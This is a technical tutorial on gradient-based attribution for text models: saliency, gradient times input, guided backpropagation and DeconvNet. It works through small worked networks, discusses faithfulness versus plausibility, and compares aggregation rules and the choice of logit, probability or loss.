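# Saliency, gradient times input and guided backpropagation for text models: how they work and where they fail

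## How a text model computes its output, and what an attribution score claims

Saliency, gradient times input and guided backpropagation are methods for explaining the output of a neural network, a program that turns numbers into other numbers through layers of simple arithmetic. For text, each method gives every input word an attribution score, a number for how much that word matters to one output. People usually display the scores as a heat-map, with the highest-scoring words in the darkest shade. All three methods compute the scores by sending a signal backwards through the network, retracing its forward calculation from output to input. They differ in how they alter or use that signal.

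### From a review to a verdict

The example here is a classifier that sorts film reviews into positive and negative, applied to the review "never a dull moment". It follows a design that *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2024) uses to introduce neural networks for text, but it is small enough that the arithmetic is easy to check. Its numbers are illustrative.

Software first splits the text into tokens, the words or pieces of words that a text model takes as input. In an example from Mindful Modeler's *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs*, the question "Is this the Krusty Krab?" becomes eight tokens, with "Krusty" split into "Kr" and "usty". In the film review, each of the four words is one token.

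The model then uses a lookup table to replace each token with its embedding, a vector (a list of numbers) learned during training. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries, few of which have an obvious meaning. The embeddings in this example have two entries. The first is high for negation words, and the second is high for words of disapproval.

- never: (4.0, 0.0)
- a: (0.4, 0.2)
- dull: (0.2, 3.6)
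- moment: (0.2, 0.2)

The classifier averages the four embeddings, which gives (1.2, 1.0), and passes the average to a hidden layer. Each unit in that layer computes a weighted sum of the average's entries, adds a constant called the bias, and applies an activation function. Here that function is ReLU, which leaves positive values unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Jurafsky and Martin show that without a nonlinear activation function, any number of layers would be equivalent to a single layer.

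This hidden layer has two units. Unit A adds the two entries and subtracts 1, which gives 1.2, and ReLU leaves that unchanged. Unit B subtracts the negation entry from the disapproval entry, which gives −0.2, and ReLU turns that into 0. Unit B in effect detects disapproval that negation doesn't cancel, and it is inactive for this review.

The output layer computes one raw score per class, called a logit. The positive logit is A − 2B = 1.2, and the negative logit is 2B − A = −1.2. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The probability that the review is positive is 0.92.

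A language model that generates text ends in the same way, except that its classes are all the tokens it could produce next. GPT-5 has about 200,000 of them, according to Mindful Modeler. Any method that explains how a model classifies a review can therefore also explain how a language model chooses the next token.

### The gradient and backpropagation

A gradient measures the rate at which an output changes when an input changes slightly. *An Exercise in Backpropagation* (Nerrise, 2026), a set of Stanford teaching slides, approximates it for one variable as (f(x + h) − f(x)) / h, where h is a small change in x. With many inputs, the gradient is the vector of all these rates. Engineers mostly use gradients in training, where the output is the network's error and the inputs are its weights. Attribution methods keep the weights fixed and measure how a logit responds to changes in the embeddings.

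Suppose the first entry of "never" rises from 4.0 to 4.1. The first entry of the average then rises from 1.2 to 1.225, and unit A rises by the same 0.025. Unit B's sum falls from −0.2 to −0.225, but its output stays at 0. The positive logit therefore rises by 0.025, and dividing this by the original change of 0.1 gives a gradient of 0.25.

Nudging entries one at a time would take far too long in a real model. Backpropagation finds all the rates in a single backward pass, using the chain rule of calculus. Each step of the network takes the signal arriving from the output side, multiplies it by its own local rate of change, and hands the product to the step before it. For the review the pass runs as follows:

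1. The signal starts as 1 at the positive logit.
2. The output weights turn it into 1 for unit A and −2 for unit B.
3. Each ReLU multiplies by 1 if its unit was active and by 0 if it was not. Unit A passes on 1, unit B passes on 0.
4. Unit A's weights send a signal of 1 to each entry of the average.
5. The averaging step divides by four, so each entry of each embedding receives 0.25.

An inactive ReLU blocks the signal for a simple reason. Unit B's sum is −0.2, and whether a slight change moves it to −0.19 or −0.21, the unit still puts out 0. No small change to the input can reach the output by that route, so zero is the correct rate. (At a sum of exactly zero the rate does not exist, and conventions differ: Jurafsky and Martin set it to 1, Nerrise to 0.)

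All four tokens have the same gradient because averaging treats every position alike. This does not happen in the networks most widely used today.

### What a transformer adds

Most current language models are transformers, which pass a vector for each token through a stack of similar blocks. A later draft of *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives the number of blocks as 12 to 96 or more. Each block contains attention, layer normalisation and a feedforward layer, which works like the hidden layer described above.

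Attention brings information from other tokens into a token's vector by computing a weighted sum of vectors from the tokens that token can attend to. The weights come from a softmax over scores that measure how well the token matches each of them. Changing one embedding can therefore change both the vectors in the sum and their weights.

Layer normalisation takes the vector of a single token, subtracts the mean of its entries and divides by their standard deviation, so every entry of the result depends on every entry of the input. Doubling the whole input vector leaves the result almost unchanged.

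Many transformers also replace ReLU with a smooth activation function such as GELU or SiLU. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed GELU in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*. It multiplies its input x by Φ(x), the probability that a draw from a standard normal distribution falls below x. *Hadamax Encoding* (2025) lists the language models BERT and GPT as GELU's most notable applications. SiLU instead multiplies x by the logistic function 1/(1 + e^−x). Both functions are close to ReLU for large positive or negative inputs, but they bend gradually around zero and can output small negative values.

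This difference affects the backward pass, because the derivative of GELU is generally not zero for negative inputs. *Complexity Measures for Neural Networks with General Activation Functions Using Path-based Norms* (2020) gives the derivative as Φ(x) + xφ(x), where φ(x) is the height of the normal curve at x. At unit B's sum of −0.2 it is about 0.34, so about a third of the signal would pass back through the unit, whereas ReLU would pass none. At −1 it is about −0.08, so the signal would be much weaker and its sign reversed. Much of the theory of these methods relies on dividing units into active and inactive, and that division holds only approximately in a GELU network.

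### Four questions behind one number

An attribution score is a claim that a token mattered to an output, and by how much. "Mattered" is a loose word. Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Explainability*, a tutorial on gradient methods for image classifiers, observe that the literature uses attribution, relevance, importance, contribution, sensitivity and saliency as synonyms. They are not synonyms in ordinary English, and readers take a score as the answer to at least four different questions:

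- What happens to the output if the word changes slightly?
- What happens if someone removes the word?
- How much of the output did the word contribute?
- Which words would a person point to?

For the film review, it is possible to work out what the classifier's own arithmetic implies for everything except the person's choice.

| Token | Change in positive logit per unit change in an embedding entry | Change in positive logit when the token is removed | Contribution to positive logit |
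|---|---|---|---|
| never | 0.25 | −2.73 | 1.00 |
| a | 0.25 | +0.53 | 0.15 |
| dull | 0.25 | −0.53 | 0.95 |
| moment | 0.25 | +0.60 | 0.10 |

Slight changes to the embeddings give all four words the same score. But if "never" is removed, the classifier averages the remaining three embeddings, unit B becomes active, and the probability of a positive verdict drops from 0.92 to 0.04. The gradient doesn't reflect this because unit B was inactive at the point where the gradient was taken. An embedding slightly different from that of "never" belongs to no word, so the gradient describes the network's behaviour at inputs that no review could produce.

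The contribution column divides up the logit itself. While unit B is inactive, the positive logit equals a quarter of the sum of all the embedding entries, minus the bias of 1, and each token's contribution is its part of that sum. The four contributions add up to 2.20, and subtracting the bias gives the logit of 1.2. The contributions of "never" and "dull" are almost equal, although removing "never" has five times the effect of removing "dull".

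A person would probably underline "never" and "dull", or perhaps the whole idiom, because they know English. They would make the same choice for any classifier that labeled the review positive, including one that had merely learned to associate "moment" with praise.

The habit of treating these questions as one understandably comes from linear models, where the output is a constant plus a weight times each input. Nielsen and colleagues begin with this case, in which the gradient is the set of weights. A weight times its input is both that input's contribution and the amount the output loses when the input is set to zero, so one calculation answers every question except what a person would say. The answers differ once a network has hidden layers, but the linear intuition still appears in teaching. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a course page on attribution for language models, explains gradient methods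 by saying that a token is important if changing it would change the output a lot. This replaces a slight change in a vector with the exchange of a word. The safer reading is the page's later warning that a high score does not prove a token necessary.

### Faithful and plausible

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two qualities that earlier work had often conflated. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model arrived at its output. Attribution scores can have either quality without the other. If a classifier relied on "moment", a heat-map with "moment" in the darkest shade would be faithful even though it looked wrong to readers. A heat-map that picked out "never" and "dull" instead would be plausible but would mislead them about how the classifier worked.

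The second heat-map, which is plausible but unfaithful, is the more dangerous. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who consults a model's prediction of whether an offender will reoffend. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge has a false account of the prediction and no reason to doubt it. A heat-map can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking heat-maps and would make better decisions, even though the highlighted tokens had nothing to do with the model's calculation.

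Faithfulness is hard to measure because the obvious check, comparing the scores with the model's true reasoning, requires already knowing the reasoning that the scores were meant to reveal. Jacovi and Goldberg rule out human judges for this reason, because anyone able to tell whether an explanation is faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also reject human-made answer keys, because an explanation of a wrong prediction should identify whatever caused the error, and a sensible annotator would never mark that.

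Even complete knowledge of a network does not always yield one true score per word. In the film review, removing "dull" lowers the positive logit by 0.53, but if "never" has already been removed, removing "dull" raises it by 1.53. The word therefore supports a positive verdict when "never" is present and counts against it when "never" is absent, and no single number can express both effects. Jacovi and Goldberg find that tests of heat-maps commonly assume that the parts of an input contribute independently, which they decline to endorse. They also expect every method to fail somewhere, since an explanation simplifies the model and so loses information. They propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, which may be high for one model, task or group of inputs and low for another. Their paper is an opinion piece and leaves open how to measure that degree, but its argument is persuasive,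 because a single counter-example shows that a method can fail but gives little evidence of how often it does.

Researchers have no true answer to check the scores against, so they use indirect evidence. Mathematical analysis can prove what a method's scores must equal for networks that meet the proof's assumptions. A randomisation test replaces the trained weights with random ones. If the scores barely change, they cannot depend much on what the network learned, though scores that do change may still be wrong. Researchers also construct tasks in which they know the decisive words because they planted them. This comes closest to having a true answer, but the task is artificial.

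Deletion tests remove or mask the highest-scoring tokens and measure how far the output falls. Bau Lab calls removal the "ground truth", but concedes that it produces unnatural inputs. "Never a moment" is one such input, and a network's response to it may reveal little about how the network handled the original sentence. Deletion tests also favour methods that estimate the effect of removal over methods that measure something else. Comparison with human annotation measures plausibility, regardless of how the study's title describes it. Agreement between methods is weak support when they share a gradient, because they can also share its errors, though Bau Lab counts agreement as a reason for confidence.

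## The three methods and how each changes the plain gradient

Saliency is the gradient at the embeddings, computed by ordinary backpropagation. Gradient times input multiplies this gradient by the embeddings. Guided backpropagation changes the backward pass by setting negative gradients to zero at every ReLU.

A very small network is enough to show how far apart the results can be. Its text has three words, each with a one-number embedding: x1 = 3, x2 = 1 and x3 = 1. The network has three hidden units, no biases and a single output f:

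- h1 = ReLU(x1 + 2·x2) = ReLU(5) = 5
- h2 = ReLU(x3) = ReLU(1) = 1
- h3 = ReLU(x3 − x1) = ReLU(−2) = 0
- f = 2·h1 − 5·h2 + h3 = 10 − 5 + 0 = 5

Units h1 and h2 are active for this text, and h3 is inactive.

### Saliency

Saliency scores each entry of an embedding by the derivative of the output with respect to that entry, ∂f/∂x, at the actual input. Most users then drop the sign and keep only the size.

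In the example, the backward pass starts at f and reaches h1 with a signal of 2, h2 with −5 and h3 with 1, because those are the output weights. The ReLUs at h1 and h2 let their signals through, and the ReLU at h3 blocks its signal. Word 1 feeds h1 with a weight of 1, so it receives 2. Word 2 feeds h1 with a weight of 2, so it receives 4. Word 3 receives −5 through h2. The gradient is therefore (2, 4, −5). Word 3 ranks first by absolute value, but dropping the sign hides that it pushes the output down.

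Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, proposed the method for image classifiers under the name "class saliency map". They credit Baehrens and colleagues with a similar technique from 2010. Their argument starts from a linear model, where the size of each weight shows how important its pixel is. A deep network is not linear, but near any one image a first-order Taylor expansion approximates it by a linear function whose weights are the derivatives. Simonyan and colleagues add a second interpretation, that the size of the derivative indicates which pixels need to change least to affect the score most. Both arguments apply to small changes around the image, not to removing a pixel or a word.

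Their aim was to find where an object is in a picture, using a network trained only on labels such as "dog". They converted the saliency maps into boxes around objects and entered a 2013 localisation contest. With five guesses allowed per image, the method failed on 46.4% of the test images, against 29.9% for the winner, which had learned from object locations. That is a respectable result for a network that wasn't trained to locate objects, and it means that high saliency often falls on the object. It is weak evidence that the maps are faithful, though, because if a classifier recognised boats by the water around them, a faithful map would highlight the water and do badly in the contest.

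Kindermans, Müller and colleagues (2016), in *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors on the interpretation of neural networks*, warn against a related misreading, treating the gradient as a map of where the information lies. Suppose, for example, that one input contains a signal plus some interference, and a second contains only the interference. A linear model can recover the signal by subtracting the second input from the first, with weights of 1 and −1. Saliency then gives both inputs the same score. The second input's score is faithful, because the model does use that input, but the input itself contains no evidence of the class.

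Simonyan and colleagues differentiate the logit rather than the softmax probability. The probability of a class can also rise because the logits of other classes fall, a reason they give when describing a companion technique that generates an image to maximise a class's score. Another reason to prefer the logit is that softmax flattens out as a prediction becomes confident, so the gradient of the probability shrinks. For the film review "never a dull moment", increasing an embedding entry raises the positive logit at a rate of 0.25 per unit, but the probability at only about 0.04 per unit.

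### Gradient times input

Gradient times input multiplies each entry of the gradient by the matching entry of the embedding. Adding up the products for one token gives a single score:

score of token i = Σ (∂f/∂x_i,d) · x_i,d, summed over the entries d of its embedding

Gradient times input follows from the same Taylor expansion that justifies saliency. When the input moves by a small step, the output changes by roughly the gradient times that step. Setting a token's embedding to zero is a step of minus the embedding, so the output should fall by roughly the gradient times the embedding. This estimate is exact if the network is linear between the embedding and zero. Otherwise it can be wrong by any amount, because the step is not small.

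For the three words the scores are 2·3 = 6, 4·1 = 4 and −5·1 = −5. Word 1 now ranks first because its embedding is three times as large as the others. The scores add up to 5, the network's output. This property, called completeness, holds here because the network has no biases. The earlier "contribution" figures for the film review are also gradient times input, but their sum exceeds the logit by 1, the size of the bias.

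Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, described the product of the gradient and the input as an estimate of the effect of setting the input to zero. They compared it with their own method, DeepLIFT, which scores an input by how far it moves each unit from that unit's activation on a chosen reference input. On photographs, they judged by eye that multiplying by the input substantially improved saliency maps.

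They were less satisfied with gradient times input on DNA. They trained a network to distinguish sequences containing two short patterns, GATA and CAGATG, from sequences containing only one of them. In the one sequence they show, gradient times input missed GATA, while DeepLIFT found both patterns. One sequence does not establish a failure rate, but the researchers had planted the patterns themselves, so they knew both were there.

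Later work sometimes gives a different reason for the multiplication. Kim, Koo and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, list gradient times input among the methods that try to alleviate saturation, where an input matters but its gradient is near zero. Multiplication cannot do that by itself, because a zero gradient gives a zero product whatever the embedding. Shrikumar and colleagues proposed DeepLIFT because gradient-based scores have this weakness.

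Gradient times input can also be derived by dividing the output among the inputs. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, works backwards through the network and divides each unit's share among its inputs, in proportion to what each input added to the unit's sum. In the example, h1 contributes 10 to the output f = 5, h2 contributes −5 and h3 contributes nothing. Word 1 contributes 3 to the sum at h1 and word 2 contributes 2, so h1's share of 10 splits into 6 and 4. All of h2's share of −5 goes to word 3. The result is (6, 4, −5), the same as gradient times input.

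Kindermans and colleagues and Shrikumar and colleagues each proved that LRP gives the same scores as gradient times input in certain networks. LRP multiplies by each hidden unit's activation when it assigns the unit a share of the output score, then divides by the same activation when it splits that share among the unit's inputs. The activation cancels, leaving the chain of weights between input and output, which is the gradient, times the input. The proof by Kindermans and colleagues covers networks with ReLU and max-pooling (which keeps only the largest value in a group), provided that each bias counts as an input with a constant value of 1. It does not cover attention or layer normalisation, so it does not apply to transformers as it stands.

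For networks covered by the proof, one derivation shows that the gradient times input scores and the bias contributions add up exactly to the output, while the other treats each score as only an estimate of how the output would change if that embedding were set to zero.

Gradient times input makes image maps look cleaner partly because multiplying by a zero pixel always gives zero. Kindermans and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits, in which the background pixels are zero, and then added increasing amounts of random noise to the images. The gradient times input map was very crisp without noise but deteriorated as the noise increased, while plain saliency, which had looked messier at the start, stayed fairly stable. Embeddings have no such blank background. Even the word "a" in the film review has non-zero entries, so the multiplication does not clean up a text heat-map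 in the same way. A zero embedding is also not a natural way to represent absence, because a vector of zeros usually belongs to no word, whereas a black pixel is a normal part of a digit image.

### DeconvNet and guided backpropagation

Guided backpropagation grew out of a method for a different task. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, wanted to see which visual patterns excite a given unit deep inside an image classifier. Their DeconvNet keeps that unit's activation, sets all others in the layer to zero, and runs the layers in reverse until it reaches the pixels. Each reversed layer has three steps:

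1. It undoes max-pooling by putting each value back in the position of the original maximum. The forward pass records these positions, called switches.
2. It applies ReLU to the backward signal, which removes negative values.
3. It sends the signal back through the layer's own filters, in transposed form.

Zeiler and Fergus justify the second step as part of reconstructing a layer's activations. ReLU keeps those activations from being negative in the forward pass, so a valid reconstruction should not be negative either. This requirement is sensible for showing what a layer contained, but it does not follow from how the output would respond to a change in the input.

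Simonyan and colleagues found that DeconvNet and backpropagation treat filters and max-pooling identically and differ only at the ReLU step. There, backpropagation passes signals of either sign through units that were active in the forward pass, while DeconvNet passes only positive signals, whether or not the unit was active.

Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, built an image classifier without max-pooling and found that DeconvNet worked less well on it. Such a network has no switches, which were DeconvNet's only source of information about the particular image during the backward pass. This had little effect on the lower layers, where a single pattern could represent what excites a unit. Units in higher layers respond to many different images, and DeconvNet no longer produced sharp, recognisable shapes for them.

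Springenberg and colleagues applied both conditions at each ReLU, so that a signal passes only if the unit was active and the signal is positive. The pattern of active units ties the result to the image, as the switches did. The second condition removes signals from units that would reduce the activation under study. They called the combination guided backpropagation because the signal from the higher layers adds guidance to the usual backward pass.

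Springenberg and colleagues judged the result by the quality of the pictures. To give DeconvNet a fair chance, they added max-pooling to their trained network so that switches were available, and they also tried a second network that had used max-pooling from the start. Guided backpropagation gave cleaner pictures in both cases. They state that neither DeconvNet nor guided backpropagation computes a true gradient. They did not test whether the classifier's decision depended on the highlighted regions, but they had less need to because their purpose was to visualise learned features.

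Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, write the ReLU rules of saliency, DeconvNet and guided backpropagation as one formula. Let y be the value that enters a ReLU in the forward pass, and let R be the signal that reaches the same ReLU from the output side. The signal T that continues towards the input is

T = h(R) · g′(y)

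where g′ is the derivative of g. The methods differ only in their choice of the functions h and g.

| Method | h(R) | g(y) | Condition for the signal to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | R | ReLU(y) | Unit active |
| DeconvNet | ReLU(R) | y | Signal positive |
| Guided backpropagation | ReLU(R) | ReLU(y) | Unit active and signal positive |

Gradient times input needs no row of its own, because its backward pass is the same as that of saliency.

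In the three-word network, the values entering the ReLUs are y = (5, 1, −2), and the signals arriving from the output are R = (2, −5, 1). Saliency passes on (2, −5, 0). Guided backpropagation also removes the −5 and passes on (2, 0, 0). The first-layer weights turn this into word scores of (2, 4, 0), so word 2 now ranks first.

DeconvNet passes on (2, 0, 1) because its rule does not depend on whether h3 was active. Word 1 then receives 2 through h1 and −1 through h3, and the scores are (1, 4, 1). Word 3 gets its positive score through h3, which contributed nothing to the output.

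Captum, a software library of attribution methods, uses one setting to switch between guided backpropagation and DeconvNet. Guided backpropagation applies ReLU to the gradient after it has passed back through the unit's ordinary ReLU rule, while DeconvNet applies ReLU directly to the gradient arriving at the unit.

Nie and colleagues point out that in a linear model, the formula reduces both DeconvNet and guided backpropagation to saliency. The same happens in any network that uses only activation functions other than ReLU, such as tanh, unless someone extends the rule to cover them.

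Guided backpropagation removes negative backward signals inside the network, before the signals from different units combine, so its result is not simply the positive part of the gradient. The film classifier shows this effect if the review loses its first word and becomes "a dull moment". Unit B, which detects disapproval that negation doesn't cancel, is now active, and the positive logit is −1.53. The backward signal is 1 at unit A and −2 at unit B.

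Ordinary backpropagation combines the two signals and gives every token a gradient of 1.00 for the negation entry and −0.33 for the disapproval entry. This is correct, because more negation would raise the positive logit and more disapproval would lower it. Guided backpropagation blocks the signal at unit B and gives 0.33 for both entries. The negation entry loses two-thirds of its score, because negation raises the positive logit mostly by suppressing unit B. The disapproval entry has the wrong sign, so more disapproval appears to raise the positive logit.

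Guided backpropagation's removal of negative gradients matters for text because words such as "not", "never" and "hardly" often work by cancelling the effect of other words. Suppose a network implements this with one unit that suppresses a second unit, and the second unit lowers the output. The first unit then raises the output, but the gradient at the second unit is negative, so guided backpropagation stops it there. How often trained language models work this way is an empirical question.

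Removing negative signals doesn't guarantee positive scores. After the signal passes the last ReLU on its way back, it is still multiplied by the first layer's weights, and a negative weight there can make the score negative.

Kim and colleagues later generalised the guided rule with Rectified Gradient, which multiplies a unit's activation by the signal that reaches it and lets the signal through only if the product exceeds a threshold. A threshold of zero gives exactly the guided rule because ReLU activations are never negative, so the product is positive only when the unit is active and the signal is positive. Higher thresholds also remove weak positive signals. Kim and colleagues raised the threshold because, at zero, the maps tended to reconstruct the input image instead of highlighting the important regions.

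### Checking the scores by setting words to zero

In a network of this size it is easy to set each embedding to zero in turn and run the forward pass again.

| Word | Saliency (signed) | Gradient times input | Guided backpropagation | DeconvNet | Actual fall in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | −5 | −5 | 0 | 1 | −5 |

Gradient times input gives the exact effect of setting word 2 or word 3 to zero. Setting word 2 to zero lowers the sum at h1 from 5 to 3, so h1 stays active and f falls linearly. Setting word 3 to zero lowers h2 to exactly 0 and leaves h3 inactive, so f rises from 5 to 10.

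For word 1, the estimate is 6 and the true fall is 5. As x1 goes from 3 to 1, the output falls by 2 per unit, as the gradient predicts, for a total of 4. Below 1, x3 − x1 becomes positive and h3 switches on. h3 then adds back half of what h1 loses, so the output falls by only 1 as x1 goes from 1 to 0. h3 does not affect the gradient at x1 = 3, just as unit B did not affect the gradient for the film review.

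Saliency gives word 3 a score two and a half times the size of word 1's, although setting either of them to zero changes the output by the same amount. The scores differ because saliency measures the effect per unit of change, and setting word 1 to zero lowers its value by three units, a larger change than for word 3.

Guided backpropagation has the most serious mismatch, because it gives word 3 a score of 0 when the word lowers the output by 5. A word with no effect would also score 0, so a reader of the heat-map could not tell an irrelevant word from the strongest counter-evidence in the text. One could defend the score by saying that the method is meant to show only what raises the output, which is consistent with Springenberg and colleagues' aim.

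All this comes from a network built to make the methods disagree, so it does not show how often they disagree in trained models.

### How the methods reached text

*Extraction of Salient Sentences from Labelled Documents* (Denil, Demiraj and de Freitas, 2014) adapted the idea of Simonyan and colleagues to film reviews, to pick out the sentences that mattered most for a review's sentiment. The network combined word embeddings into a vector for each sentence, then combined the sentence vectors into one for the whole review.

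Instead of a logit, they differentiated the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. They inverted the network's prediction, treated the inverted label as if it were correct, and backpropagated the resulting large loss. They also wanted a derivative with respect to the word itself rather than the entries of its embedding. For this they wrote each word as a one-hot vector, a list with one place for every word in the vocabulary, containing a 1 at the word's own place and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying the embedding table by this vector picks out the word's embedding. By the chain rule, the derivative with respect to that 1 is

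∂L/∂(one-hot entry) = δ · w

where L is the loss, δ is the gradient that reaches the embedding, and w is the embedding itself. The dot product multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. Denil and colleagues used its absolute value as the score of the word.

They called this saliency, but it is the size of what is now called gradient times input, except that it uses the loss. It appeared two years before the work of Shrikumar and colleagues. The derivation also justifies the method for text without relying on how a heat-map looks, because it shows that gradient times input is itself a plain gradient, taken one step further back, at the choice of word instead of the embedding. But lowering the 1 to 0 leaves a zero vector in the word's position, which is different from removing the word or replacing it with another.

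Denil and colleagues scored sentences in the same way and tested the selection with a separate, simpler classifier trained on full reviews. Its accuracy was 83.04% on full reviews, 82.84% on only the top-scoring fifth of the sentences, and 73.20% on a random fifth. The selected sentences evidently contained most of the sentiment, but the result does not show that the original network relied on them, because the test used a different model from the one that produced the scores.

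In *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2015) applied saliency in its plain form, taking the absolute value of the derivative for each of the 60 entries of every word's embedding. They displayed the results as a grid with one row per word. They compared three sentiment classifiers that process a sentence word by word: a simple recurrent network; an LSTM, whose gates control what it keeps from earlier words; and a bidirectional LSTM, which processes the sentence in both directions. For "I hate the movie", saliency was highest at "hate" in all three, and the bidirectional LSTM had almost none elsewhere.

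For the longer sentence "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting", saliency was high only in the second clause, yet the simple recurrent network correctly classified the sentence as very negative. When Li and colleagues gave the network only "though the plot is interesting", it confidently classified the clause as positive. The negative classification of the full sentence must therefore have depended on the first clause, where saliency was low. They conclude that first derivatives may be too rough an approximation for highly nonlinear models. The test covers one sentence and a type of network that few people now use, but it is a good check because it compares the heat-map with the model's behaviour rather than with a reader's expectations.

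The same work contains an early application to generated text. Li and colleagues trained a network on 4 million English sentences to reproduce its input sentence, and computed a heat-map for each word it generated. When the network was about to produce "hate", saliency was high around "hate" in the input. Towards the end of a sentence, saliency shifted from the input to the words already generated.

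*A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020) compares the three methods on three kinds of text classifier, including the transformer BERT, under the names Saliency, InputXGradient and Guided Backpropagation. It introduces the latter two as widely used improvements on Saliency. In the work that proposed or popularised them, the evidence of improvement was largely that they produced clearer pictures, which does not show whether they also give words more faithful scores.

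As with image models, each of the three methods needs only one forward pass and one backward pass to score every input token for one output. The multiplication in gradient times input and the extra ReLU in guided backpropagation add almost no computation. Explaining another output, such as a different class or the next generated token, takes another backward pass.

The direct alternative is occlusion, which replaces one token at a time with a baseline such as zero and measures the change in the output, as in the three-word example. It needs an additional forward pass for each token, or about 835 passes for a film review of average length in the data Atanasova and colleagues used for testing. They found that occlusion and the other methods that alter the input took considerably more time than the gradient methods.

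## From a vector to one score per word, and what the software computes

For each token, all three methods return a vector with as many entries as the token's embedding. A heat map needs one number per word, and the rule that turns the vector into that number is called aggregation. The methods' basic definitions don't specify this rule, but the choice can change which word ranks first.

### Four ways to combine the entries

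Take a token whose gradient is (3, −3, 0.1, −0.1). Four rules are common:

- The signed mean adds the entries and divides by how many there are, which gives 0.
- The mean of absolute values drops the minus signs first, which gives 6.2 / 4 = 1.55.
- The L2 norm squares the entries, adds the squares and takes the square root, which gives √18.02, or about 4.24.
- The sum adds the entries without dividing, which gives 0. For gradient times input, the sum is the dot product of gradient and embedding.

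The sum and the signed mean rank tokens in the same order, because every embedding in a model has the same number of entries.

Someone using the signed mean would conclude that this token has no influence, even though a small change in either of its first two entries moves the output by three times as much. The signed mean measures the effect of raising every entry by the same amount, a direction that has no special meaning in an embedding. The L2 norm is the fastest rate at which the output can rise per unit of distance in any direction. The mean of absolute values is proportional to the largest rise possible when each entry can move up or down by the same small amount, independently of the others.

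The mean of absolute values and the L2 norm can also rank tokens differently. A second token with the gradient (2, 2, −2, 2) has a mean absolute value of 2 and an L2 norm of 4. It ranks above the first token by mean absolute value but below it by L2 norm, because squaring gives more weight to large entries.

The signed mean and the mean absolute value depend on the orientation of the embedding's axes. Suppose we rotate the first two axes by 45 degrees and adjust the next layer's weights to match. The network still gives the same output for every text, but the first token's gradient becomes (4.24, 0, 0.1, −0.1). Its signed mean rises from 0 to 1.06 and its mean absolute value falls from 1.55 to 1.11, while its L2 norm stays at 4.24. The dot product of gradient and embedding also stays the same, because both vectors rotate together. This is a good reason to prefer the L2 norm or the dot product,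 though only tests on trained models can show whether their rankings are more faithful.

Entries can also cancel in a dot product, but there the cancellation is meaningful because gradient times input estimates the effect of setting the whole embedding to zero. If the first token's embedding is (1, 1, 0, 0), the products are (3, −3, 0, 0) and the score is 0, because the estimated effects of the first two entries offset each other. If the embedding is (1, −1, 0, 0), the products are (3, 3, 0, 0) and the score is 6. Taking the L2 norm of the products instead would give 4.24 in both cases, and the scores would no longer add up to the output in networks where completeness holds.

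### Keeping or losing the sign

The signed mean, the sum and the dot product can give a word a negative score. The mean of absolute values and the L2 norm are always zero or positive, so they give a high score to any word with a strong effect, whether it raises or lowers the output.

Ding and Koehn (2021), in *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models*, give the example of a language model that reads "U.S. companies wanting to expand in Europe" and predicts "are" as the next word. The plural "companies" supports "are", but the singular "U.S." and "Europe" could lead the model to predict "is". Ding and Koehn therefore expected the two singular nouns to get negative scores, which a norm cannot produce. For this reason they used the dot product in their main tests, although the norm performed about equally well with the plain gradient. They list the dot-product scores from the plain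 gradient as "vanilla gradient", but multiplying by the embedding makes them gradient times input.

A rule can also keep a sign that readers misread. For the shortened film review "a dull moment", the gradient of the positive logit is (1.00, −0.33) at every token. The signed mean for "dull" is therefore +0.33, which looks like support for a positive verdict. The embedding of "dull" is (0.2, 3.6), and its dot product with the gradient is −1.00. Only the dot product includes the word's large disapproval entry, so only the dot product's sign indicates which way the word itself pushes the output.

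### Logit, probability or loss

The score also depends on which output the software differentiates. Write z for a logit, p for a probability, c for the class under explanation and k for each class in turn. The gradient of the probability is then

∂p_c/∂x = p_c · (∂z_c/∂x − Σ_k p_k · ∂z_k/∂x)

With two classes, this simplifies to p(1 − p) times the gradient of the difference between the two logits. The factor p(1 − p) shrinks quickly as the model becomes confident:

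| Lead of the chosen class's logit | Probability p | Factor p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2.4 | 0.917 | 0.076 |
| 5 | 0.9933 | 0.0066 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.000045 |

The second row is the review "never a dull moment". Its factor explains why the probability responds much more weakly than the logit for that review. In the last row, the probability is already close to 1, and its gradient is close to zero even if the model relies heavily on a word.

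Within a single text, the factor is the same for every token, so it does not change their ranking. It can mislead when scores are compared between texts or averaged over a dataset, because the texts on which the model is least certain tend to dominate.

Differentiating the logit of one class avoids the shrinking, but a word that raises every logit equally would get a high score although it does nothing to favour that class. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so such a word changes no probability. Differentiating the gap between two logits avoids both problems, and some studies of text generation use such contrasts. The second problem doesn't arise in the film classifier, because the negative logit is always minus the positive one.

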